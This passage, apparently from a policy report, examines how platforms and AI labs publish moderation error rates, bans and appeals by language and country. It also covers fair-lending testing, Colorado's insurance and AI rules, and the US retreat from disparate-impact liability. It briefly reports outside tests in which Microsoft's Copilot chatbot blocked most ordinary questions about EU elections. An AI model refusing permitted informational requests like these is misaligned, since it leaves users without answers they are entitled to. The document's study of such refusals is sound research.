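Snapchat's result is impossible, so its three figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. TikTok seems to have tested its software almost entirely on posts that broke the rules, while about one in 100 posts in YouTube's set did, so YouTube's higher accuracy doesn't show that its software is better. If YouTube's recall figure is taken at face value, its software caught about one in 670 rule-breaking posts. YouTube reported advertisements separately, with recall of almost 100%.

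The wording of the templates may partly explain this. Under the templates, platforms report the three measures "for automatically removed content". A platform that took this literally would look only at removed posts. That sample contains no violating posts that the system missed, so recall would always be 100% and accuracy would equal precision. To get a meaningful recall, the platform has to include some posts it left up, and the wording does not specify which ones.

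### Where the reports and the database conflict

The reports and the database should describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two by counting the actions each platform took on its own initiative against content that broke its rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
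| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X has missing entries because it sends the database only statements about illegal content, but it is unclear why it reads the duty so narrowly. It also marked nearly all its database entries as involving no automation, although it made most of those decisions on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no database entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that some companies use separate teams or systems for their reports and their database entries.

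*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024), an earlier study of 131 million database entries, found that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion. The new templates have reduced that discretion less than their detail suggests. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, examined the same reports and found that the eight platforms had put about 240 million decisions into vague "other" categories. Those categories held 91% of Snapchat's decisions and 70% of Facebook's.

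A change in how platforms classify violations can also look like a change in how often they occur. The centre reports that when Snapchat adopted the templates, its count of user notices about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100. Nothing suggests that the abuse itself fell that much. Figures from before and after July 2025 therefore can't be read as a continuous trend.

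### What the language breakdowns reveal

Only Facebook and Instagram gave error indicators for all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn reported by language and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of its content, and that some content has no identifiable language. Country figures are a poor replacement for language figures because a figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German.

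Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025 and predates the templates, uses the overturn rate, the share of automated removals that Facebook later restored. The rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, a difference that an average would hide. The table lists some of these rates beside the number of moderators Meta reported for Facebook and Instagram in the following six months, as compiled by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

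| Language | Automated removals later restored | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 2,961 |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 1,923 |
| Danish | 16.2% | 25 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 2 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |

Meta also gave an overall rate of 4.1%. This is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages, so it must cover something else as well. It combines Facebook with Instagram and seems to include more than ordinary posts. A reader who saw only the overall rate would have badly underestimated how often Facebook restored posts in Italian (23.1%) or German (18.5%).

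The report does not give the number of removals in each language, so readers cannot tell whether a language's rate is based on 80 posts or 80,000. The lower rate for Estonian than for Spanish could mean that Facebook's software works better in Estonian, but it could also mean that few Estonian speakers appealed, or that the three Estonian-speaking moderators had little time to reconsider.

### Why a reversal rate measures only contested errors

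Platforms usually discover wrong removals through user appeals. Suppose software wrongly removes 100 of 1,000 posts in one language and 200 of 1,000 in another. Users appeal 80 of the wrong removals in the first language and 40 in the second. If the platform restores all of these posts, the overturn rates are 8% and 4%. The software then appears to make half as many mistakes in the second language, although it actually makes twice as many.

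Facebook's own figures leave the error rate of its content removals very uncertain. In the first half of 2025 it removed 23.8 million items of ordinary content in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,000 items. It therefore restored 3.3% of what it removed and 35% of what users contested, though these percentages are approximate because some of the complaints concerned earlier removals. The error rate was 3.3% if all the uncontested removals were correct, but 35% if they were wrong as often as the contested ones.

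People do not contest decisions in proportion to how often the decisions are wrong. Users complained about 21% of removals for hateful conduct and won 12% of those complaints. They complained about 14% of removals for nudity and sexual activity but won 55% of those complaints. Complaint rates also vary between platforms. In the second half of 2025, users made roughly one complaint for every 20 moderation decisions on TikTok and one for every 150 on Snapchat.

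*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms across the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. This is good evidence that appeals are worth having, but as with appealed insurance denials, the contested decisions may not be typical of the rest. Users can also go to an outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It can correct a platform's poor review of an appeal, but it still hears only from people who bring a case.

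Reviewers can measure accuracy without relying on complaints by checking a random sample of decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* says that more than 90% of Facebook's removals worldwide, and more than 87% of Instagram's, were correct. The company's later EU reports give a precision of 96% and 97%, but those figures cover automated removals in Europe, so the difference does not show an improvement. Meta should publish the worldwide figures by language too.

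Sampling works only if the reviewers are more accurate than the software. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it now uses AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. If a moderation model fails to recognise hate speech in Maltese, a similar model used for measurement may miss it too, and the report would not show the failure.

### Why language is an imperfect stand-in for a group of people

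Language is the only grouping the Act prescribes for error rates. It is a useful one because platforms can usually detect language without asking users about themselves, and because software works better in some languages than others. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which software ranks posts and people review the worst. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators greatly reduced how much hate speech users saw in German, but a comparable result in Arabic required at least ten times as many. The difference came partly from the number of posts and partly from how well the software detected hate speech.

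People who share a language can differ in ethnicity, religion and nationality, so an error rate for each language can hide differences between these groups. Suppose software checks 1,000 harmless French posts, 900 by members of the majority and 100 by members of a minority who use words that the software mistakes for abuse. It wrongly removes 5% of the majority's posts and 25% of the minority's, which is 45 + 25 = 70 posts. The published error rate for French would be 7%, which wouldn't show that the minority's posts were five times as likely to be wrongly removed.

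The breakdown by official EU language also leaves out many of the people most at risk. It does not require figures for Arabic, Turkish, Russian or Romani, which have millions of speakers in Europe but are not official EU languages. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts, examines automated moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, where error rates are typically high. It describes, for example, platforms that removed legitimate Tamil news articles but left ethnic hatred in Swahili online.

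The choice of measure should also account for both wrongful removals and missed harmful content. A system that can barely process a language may remove almost nothing in it, and so produce few wrongful removals and few appeals. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both error rates for each language and dialect, and warns platforms not to treat a lack of flagged content as evidence that nothing harmful happened. Reporting by dialect would show some differences that reporting by language misses, but dialects are harder to identify, and figures for small dialects raise problems of sample size and privacy.

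### What the AI labs publish about real use

An AI lab makes some decisions about its users directly. It bans accounts, considers appeals and reports suspected child abuse, and its model refuses some requests. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, gives figures for all of these except refusals. The table compares them with figures for the second half of 2024 from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

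| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 (3.3% of bans) | 398,000 (3.5% of bans) |
| Appeals that succeeded | 1,500 (4.2% of appeals) | 42,000 (10.6% of appeals) |

Most of the increase in bans was recent, because Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The page does not explain the increase. Users may have broken the rules more often, or the company may have caught more fake accounts or enforced its rules more strictly. The share of appeals that succeeded more than doubled, which could reflect more mistaken bans, more generous reviews or a different mix of people appealing.

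A breakdown by country would be especially useful because Anthropic bans some accounts for using its services from an unsupported region. It reports a single total that combines these bans with bans for fraud or abuse. Readers could not tell from these figures if users in one country lost their accounts by mistake far more often than users elsewhere.

For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, compared with Anthropic's 15,079 reports. The page does not give total bans or appeals. The difference in abuse reports does not measure how safe either company's products are, because the companies have different numbers of users and may detect abuse differently.

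Both companies also file reports under the Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, and the company says the templates do not always suit such a service. OpenAI warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that its data may not be comparable with other services'. For example, OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, so taking that category literally would overstate how many people lost access. Neither company had to break down its error indicators by language for 2025, because that duty applies only to the largest platforms.

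The Digital Services Act's duty to report error indicators by language may not apply to ChatGPT in 2027 either. Article 42 places this duty on very large platforms but not on very large search engines, and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission put ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier in August 2026, making it the first chatbot in that tier. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations. In late 2025, Anthropic put its own EU users well below the tier's threshold of 45 million.

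Google and Meta both develop AI models, but the real-use figures they publish by group are for their older services. Meta gives error rates by language for Facebook and Instagram, and Google gives them by country for YouTube. These figures describe the moderation of social media, not how a chatbot treats its users. Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its chatbot Gemini.

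### How test results differ from outcomes

AI labs publish far more about tests than about real use. A new model's documentation, usually called a system card or model card, often includes three kinds of results that can look like outcomes by group.

- Bias benchmarks ask questions about people from different groups. In one widely used set, called BBQ, a short text mentions two people without making clear which of them did something, and testers count how often the model picks the one who fits a stereotype.
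- Refusal tests count how often the model declines harmful requests, and how often it wrongly declines harmless ones.
- Language tests put the same exam questions to the model in several languages and compare its scores.

Researchers prepared the test questions, as with other pre-release tests, but real users ask about other things, make spelling mistakes and switch between languages. A model could refuse 1% of harmless test prompts in every language but 10% of real Greek conversations if Greek users asked more about a topic that triggers its safeguards. Filters added to the finished product can also block requests that the model alone would have answered.

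Some research falls between a test and an outcome report. In 2024, OpenAI researchers took requests from real ChatGPT conversations, had the model answer them for users with different names, and used another model to look for differences in the answers linked to the sex or race the names suggested. They found that harmful stereotypes were rare. The requests were real, but the comparison was an experiment, so the study did not measure what happened to women or Black users. It also was not a regular report that readers could use to track the result over time.

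### What the rules for AI developers require

Neither of the two main sets of rules for developers of advanced models requires them to report outcomes by user group. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report with each new model that lists, among other things, its intended uses and the languages it supports, but they do not have to report how often the model fails speakers of each language. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or damage above $1 billion.

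The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it document their models for regulators and for businesses that build on them. The documentation covers any methods they used to detect bias in training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The code does not require companies to count the users they ban.

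Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap in public reporting. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of the index, scores developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). The researchers had changed the criteria, so the fall alone does not prove that companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that the 13 companies share little or no information about their models' effects on society.

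### What a lab could measure

Labs have two good reasons for not reporting outcomes by race or religion. They generally do not know these traits, and asking for them or inferring them would bring the privacy risks and errors that lenders and Meta already face. Labs also often do not make the final decision. A bank that uses a lab's model to help assess loan applications knows who got a loan, but the lab may see only pieces of text.

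The second reason holds for loans and jobs, where the bank or employer should report. It does not hold for bans, appeals and refusals, because the lab or its model decides those. The first reason does not apply to language and country, because the lab can detect the language of a conversation and usually knows roughly where an account is.

Outsiders have already made such comparisons without a lab's help. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes tests of how often Microsoft's chatbot Copilot blocked questions about elections. Copilot blocked 93% of English questions about the EU elections, 28% of Dutch ones and 23% of Greek ones. The tests used researchers' questions rather than users' own, but they were run on the finished product.

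A lab could go further by sampling its own decisions. Suppose it drew 1,000 bans at random in each of the EU's 24 official languages and had people who speak the language check them. If 5% of the bans in one language were wrong, the error rate in the sample would usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. This would take 24,000 reviews, about 6% of the number of appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026. The sample would include people who never appealed, and the lab could publish the results without naming anyone or asking about race.

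The lab would need enough reviewers for small languages, which even Meta seems to lack. Some banned accounts would contain too little text to classify. Sampling refusals would require letting staff or another model read private conversations, so the lab would have to remove identifying details first. The results would still not show differences between people who speak the same language.

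## Who acts on the figures, and whether decisions improve

Publishing an AI lab's rate of wrongful bans in each language would change nothing until somebody acted on the figures. American lending has the longest record of how people respond to such figures. People who work on lenders' anti-discrimination programmes say that government inspections drove their work more than lawsuits did, and one study found that racial gaps in mortgages narrowed after a regulator published complaints about large banks. But in 2026 two federal agencies formally stopped treating an unjustified gap between groups as a possible violation of credit law, which removes much of the pressure that made lenders respond.

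### Who can act on a published gap

| Who acts | What they do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Choose another provider | Figures they can find and understand before they choose, and a real alternative |
| The organisation itself | Changes a practice to avoid embarrassment | A report that names it, and an audience whose opinion affects its business |
| Journalists and campaigners | Investigate | Records detailed enough to compare similar cases, and the skill to use them |
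| Plaintiffs | Sue | Knowledge that a decision harmed them, evidence of what caused it, and a law that covers it |
| Regulators | Inspect, and order changes | Legal powers, staff, access to files and the will to act |

People have the least power where they cannot choose their provider. Londoners, for example, cannot switch to a different police force because theirs makes false matches. Even where people can choose, they may not use the figures. In New York, good ratings did not bring more heart patients to the best hospitals.

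People often don't know that they have a legal claim. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Katyal describes a 2018 case in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accused Facebook of letting employers show job advertisements only to men. The ACLU's lawyer struggled to find plaintiffs because a woman on Facebook could not know which advertisements she was not seeing. Katyal adds that companies can resist disclosing how their proprietary software works. Published rates would help people discover claims, since they can reveal a pattern that no individual can see. They would help less when a company won't disclose how its software works. When applicants sued Wells Fargo, a court found that a gap in denials did not show what had caused it.

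Action through one route can also prompt action through another. Journalists' analysis of public records led to the Wells Fargo lawsuit, and a settlement with one lender can give staff at another an argument for raising standards there.

### Racial gaps after complaints became public

On 25 June 2015 the CFPB began publishing customers' narratives of their complaints about banks, along with the banks' responses. It had already released basic facts about each complaint, such as the bank's name and the type of product. Banks objected that unverified narratives would unfairly damage their reputations. The bureau answered that it would confirm that each complainant was a customer and let the bank reply in public. Each year about 700 to 900 of the published mortgage narratives, or 5% to 7%, concerned discrimination.

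Li (2024), in *Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities*, tested whether publication changed lending. The database covered only banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so Li could use a difference-in-differences design, comparing banks above that line with smaller ones before and after June 2015. If a racial gap fell from three points to one at the larger banks and from three to two at the smaller ones, the estimated effect of publication would be the extra one-point fall. Li excluded most banks with $100 billion or more in assets because they have little in common with the smaller ones.

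Li compared the interest rates of borrowers in the same cell of a grid that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use to price risk by credit score and deposit size.

| | Gap before publication | Change attributed to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, minority borrowers compared with white ones | 0.027 percentage points higher | Fell by about 0.0255 points |
| Rejection rate, minority applicants compared with similar white ones | 7.7 percentage points higher | Fell by 1.6 points |

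The gap in interest rates almost disappeared, while the gap in rejections shrank by only about a fifth. Li puts the fall in the interest gap at nearly 87%, but the two figures in the table give 94%. The amounts are small for any one household, since a difference of 0.027 percentage points on a $300,000 loan costs $81 a year. Across the market, Li estimates that publication saved minority borrowers $102 million a year in interest and helped more than 14,000 minority households a year to get a loan.

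Several groups seem to have responded. Minority customers avoided applying to banks with complaints about discrimination, and rival banks moved into areas where the complaints showed poor service. Share prices fell more at banks with discriminatory practices. The effect on interest rates was larger where discrimination attracted more public attention or carried a higher risk of lawsuits, which suggests that publicity works best when banks also risk being sued.

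The study's main weakness is that the $10 billion line also determines which banks the bureau supervises. If the bureau's inspectors became stricter about racial discrimination at large banks after 2015, the racial gap would have fallen there even without publication. Li's method removes the effects of changes at a bank that affected all its borrowers equally, but it would not remove the effects of inspections aimed at the treatment of minority borrowers. The 7.7-point gap in rejections is also far larger than the 2 points that Bhutta and colleagues found with detailed credit data, so some of it probably reflects differences in risk that Li could not observe.

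Publishing outcome figures also may not have the same effect as publishing complaints. Lenders' decisions by race were already public under HMDA throughout the period, yet Li found a further effect when the complaints appeared. One possible reason is that a borrower can understand a story about a named bank without calculating anything, while a table of denial rates is harder to interpret.

### What inspections make lenders do

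American employers and lenders have both been liable for discrimination for about half a century, but the government enforces the two sets of laws differently. The EEOC mostly waits for a worker or applicant to complain. Financial regulators can also supervise lenders, inspecting them routinely even when they don't suspect a violation. Examiners review a lender's models and files and can tell it to correct a weakness. If it doesn't, the regulator can begin formal enforcement.

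For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about what lenders do. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination. These units usually worked in a similar order, though details varied.

1. Staff rate each model by risk. A model that approves loans or sets prices gets the closest review.
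2. They check each input, to make sure that it is neither a protected characteristic such as race nor an obvious stand-in for one. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs.
3. For the riskiest models, they compare results by group, usually with race estimated from surname and address.
4. If they find a gap that concerns them, they look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well.

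Most firms carried out the last step by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few built thousands of alternative models and chose the one with the smallest gap between groups from those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original.

Participants said they did this more because of regulators than because of private lawsuits. One lawyer said that "we spend more of our time worrying about [the] regulators", because examinations happened all the time. The lawyer's team searched for alternatives and documented the search mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. A vendor who also knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there and thought insurers would not start until someone required it.

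This is good evidence about motives, and it fits what happened in hiring, where New York's regulator relied on complaints and few employers published anything. It is weaker evidence about results, because Black and colleagues did not measure whether loans became fairer. They also interviewed nobody from small lenders or state regulators, and compliance staff may exaggerate the importance of the examinations they prepare for. The unexplained gap in mortgage denials is much smaller in recent studies than it was in the early 1990s. Better compliance could explain the difference, but so could automated underwriting and better data on risk.

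The interviews also show how a lender can satisfy an examiner without changing much. Executives, not the fair lending team, decide whether to adopt a fairer model, and several participants said their firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score as meaningful. Another asked why a lender would let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a racial gap. Some teams spent their time writing memos to justify gaps. Most testing covered only race and sex because firms believed regulators were content with that, although the law also protects other groups.

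### Public figures and confidential reports

Regulators supervise firms largely in secret. Black and colleagues note that secrecy lets firms speak more candidly to regulators and may encourage them to try new methods. But it keeps outsiders from learning what examiners accept, and it can entrench practices that suit the industry and do little for borrowers.

Colorado has applied the confidential approach to insurance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers life, car and health insurers that use outside data about consumers, such as credit scores, purchasing habits or court records, and algorithms that draw on those data. These insurers must have a system for checking whether this use leads to unfair discrimination by race, and must correct any that the division's required tests detect. They must also keep an inventory of their models and a record of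 each test's method, assumptions and results.

Each year the insurer sends the division a report of up to ten pages. An officer must sign it to confirm that the company complies, or the company must submit a plan for how it will comply. Life insurers began reporting in December 2024, and car and health insurers in July 2026. The regulation places everything they submit under a confidentiality clause in the state's insurance statute.

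It does not itself specify how to measure a gap. An earlier draft for life insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, had separate sections on estimating applicants' race, testing approvals and testing premiums. Those sections would bring the division, but not the public, closer to knowing the outcomes for each group.

Under the regulation, a Colorado insurer that does not use such data or models must say so every year in a statement signed by an officer, so filing nothing is a violation. A similar requirement would have solved a problem in New York, where nobody can tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or has no covered tool.

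| | Public records of mortgage decisions | Confidential reports by Colorado insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use them | Anyone | The state regulator |
| Detail | Limited to protect applicants' privacy | Methods, results and corrections |
| If the regulator loses interest | Journalists, researchers and plaintiffs can continue | Outsiders have nothing to work with |

The last row matters most when governments change. Black and colleagues recount that the CFPB announced in a memo, before it changed any formal rule, that it would no longer pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". A regulator can quickly abandon confidential supervision, and the public may not notice, but public mortgage records at least let other people keep tracking lending outcomes by group.

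A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing basic rates for each company and keeping the methods and individual files confidential. Cofone and Strandburg argue that error rates and outcomes by group reveal neither trade secrets nor anything applicants could use to cheat, so they are a low-risk way to decide which companies should have to disclose more. Publication would also let outsiders ask why the regulator had ignored a company with an unusually large gap.

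### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's general AI law has moved away from measuring outcomes by group. A 2024 act, which never took effect, would have required organisations that use high-risk AI to take steps against discrimination by their systems. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

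The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on individuals. An organisation must tell people when it uses software to help make an important decision about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. If the decision is unfavourable, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable. Organisations must keep records of their compliance for three years.

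Those rights could help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they would not show her whether the software rejects women more often than men. She also cannot sue under the act, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

Even these duties may be enforced lightly at first. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, which objects that this statement does not bind the state and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

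### How a gap loses its legal force

Under disparate-impact law, a statistical gap between groups can have legal consequences even when nobody meant to discriminate. Suppose a car lender refuses everyone with less than five years of credit history. It approves 80% of white applicants and 56% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. A three-year minimum would predict losses just as well and raise the approval rates to 82% and 70%, a ratio of 0.85.

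For almost fifty years, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, indicated that a rule like the five-year minimum could be illegal. The lender would have had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful rule could reasonably meet that need as well. The three-year minimum would have made that difficult to show.

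In April 2026 the CFPB issued a new version, effective 21 July, which says the act does not provide for this "effects test". Under the bureau's reading, the five-year minimum is lawful unless the lender designed or applied it to disadvantage Black applicants. The gap could still help prove that intent, but the bureau no longer requires the lender to justify it.

According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in the spring that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. If examinations drove lenders' testing as much as participants told Black and colleagues, this change may matter more than the wording of the regulation.

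The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and, with other agencies, credit discrimination law, followed in August, voting 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. It also released two car dealership companies and a person who had worked for a third from some of their obligations under earlier settlements. The FTC will still pursue lenders that intentionally treat people differently.

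Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the change matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business credit. Publicity also protects consumers less in those markets, because there are no public records of card or car-loan decisions by race like those for mortgages. Small-business lenders are due to begin collecting such data in 2028. Unless the rule changes again, the bureau will then receive figures on gaps between groups that it does not regard as violations in themselves.

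### The administration's reasons and the case against them

The changes follow an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The fullest defence of them is the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which makes legal and practical arguments.

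The legal argument about credit is that the statute bans intentional discrimination and does not authorise claims based on effects alone. The CFPB agrees. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* quotes the bureau's conclusion that its old position was "not the best interpretation" of the statute. The FTC adds a constitutional argument, drawn from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in the New Haven firefighters' case, that because the government may not itself discriminate by race, it should not be able to pressure companies into doing so.

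The practical argument is that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, often for innocent reasons. If any gap can lead to a lawsuit, the only safe course is to equalize the groups' results, and officials can choose whom to pursue for political reasons. The FTC also objects to estimating race from surnames and addresses, because the government would then have to infer both the gap and its cause.

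Gaps can have innocent causes, and errors in estimated race can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. But the FTC overstates the case when it says in its press release that the theory presumes a gap must result from unlawful discrimination. In its policy statement, the FTC acknowledges the business-need defence but argues that it gives little protection in practice. The lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews seem to have found it more useful, since some comfortably defended gaps by citing projected lost profits or standard industry practice.

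The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, sets out the opposing legal view in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Congress passed the credit act in 1974, three years after the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs*, and congressional reports said the same approach should apply to credit. Congress later amended the act several times without ending such claims. In 1994 several federal agencies, including the FTC, jointly recognised them.

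The dispute is largely about how to weigh the statute's words against this history. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It said that antidiscrimination laws cover such claims when the text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the state of mind behind them, and when this fits the law's purpose. The housing act forbids making a home unavailable because of race, which describes a consequence. The credit act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, which is less clear. NCLC replies that employment law uses similar language and that the Court relied on it in *Griggs*.

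Courts don't have to accept the agencies' reading of the law. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently read the credit act as covering disparate impact, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether they will agree with the bureau now. Fair housing campaigners have asked a federal court to strike down the new rule. The campaign group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the FTC still has the authority it says it lacks.

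State law also limits the retreat. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws on credit discrimination, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a disparate impact may be illegal there. A national lender that stopped testing could still face a state regulator or a private plaintiff. But a state can regulate only lending within its borders, and a plaintiff has to find a gap between groups before suing.

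### Whether liability discourages measurement

A company that tests its software for bias may create evidence against itself. If a test finds a ratio of 0.6 and the company keeps using the software, a plaintiff who obtains the result can show that the company knew about the disparity, whereas a company that never tested can claim it didn't know. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal requirement could increase a firm's legal risk, and the same fear may explain some of the missing audits in New York. On this view, removing liability should lead companies to measure more.

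Lenders, by contrast, faced liability for disparate impact and tested regularly, because examiners expected to see the tests and a lender without any would have had to explain why. Another lawyer said that the firm would not carry out its reviews without the legal risk. Liability can discourage companies from testing when tests are optional, but it seems to encourage testing when a regulator checks whether they have done it. Removing both the liability and the examinations would make testing less risky for companies but leave them little reason to do it.

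Ending disparate-impact claims also doesn't remove a deterrent created by the ban on disparate treatment. Many lenders worry that a modeller who knows how a model affects each race might be accused of using race to build it, so they keep modellers away from demographic data and test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could run it, in case they used repeated runs to work race into the model indirectly. Clear rules on how companies may use test results would address this problem better than ending liability for unjustified gaps.

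A requirement to report to a regulator in confidence, as in Colorado, is a compromise. Companies have to look for bad results, but they don't immediately reveal them to every potential plaintiff. As a result, people harmed by the software may never find out.

### Whether companies equalise the numbers instead of fixing errors

The administration's argument about racial balancing raises a wider problem with published gaps. A company can close a gap without correcting the mistakes that caused it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. A screening tool advances all 50 qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women, because it wrongly marks applicants down for career breaks.

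| Response | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 20 women |
| Stop penalising career breaks | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | None |
| Advance 20 unqualified women | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 20 women |
| Reject 20 qualified men | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 20 women and 20 men |

A reader who saw only the ratio could not tell the last three responses apart. The last two would be unfair to individuals, and choosing applicants by sex to carry them out would generally be illegal disparate treatment.

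The risk is real, but disparate-impact law does not require equal results, because it allows a business-need defence. The search for a less discriminatory model also differs from a quota, because the lender applies the same revised model to every applicant. It might, for example, drop an input that adds little accuracy. If the lender limits the loss of performance to 1% or 2%, it can't close a gap by approving large numbers of people who are unlikely to repay.

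In Li's study, minority borrowers who had only just qualified defaulted less often than similar white borrowers before complaints became public, a sign that banks had held them to a higher standard. Afterwards that difference almost disappeared. If the banks had approved weaker minority applicants to improve their numbers, those borrowers should have started to default more often than white ones, but they did not. Most of the gap in rejections also remained, so the banks did not equalise approvals. The results are not conclusive evidence of how lenders respond to public pressure, because default rates are an unreliable test of discrimination and stricter supervision could have produced the same pattern.

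Requiring companies to explain a change in a published gap would make cosmetic responses harder. In the hiring example, an inspector could read a sample of the rejected applications and see whether the tool still marked down career breaks. The public could use the number of people advanced in each group to tell whether a ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.00 because 20 fewer men got through or because 20 more women did, although the counts alone could not show whether those women were qualified.
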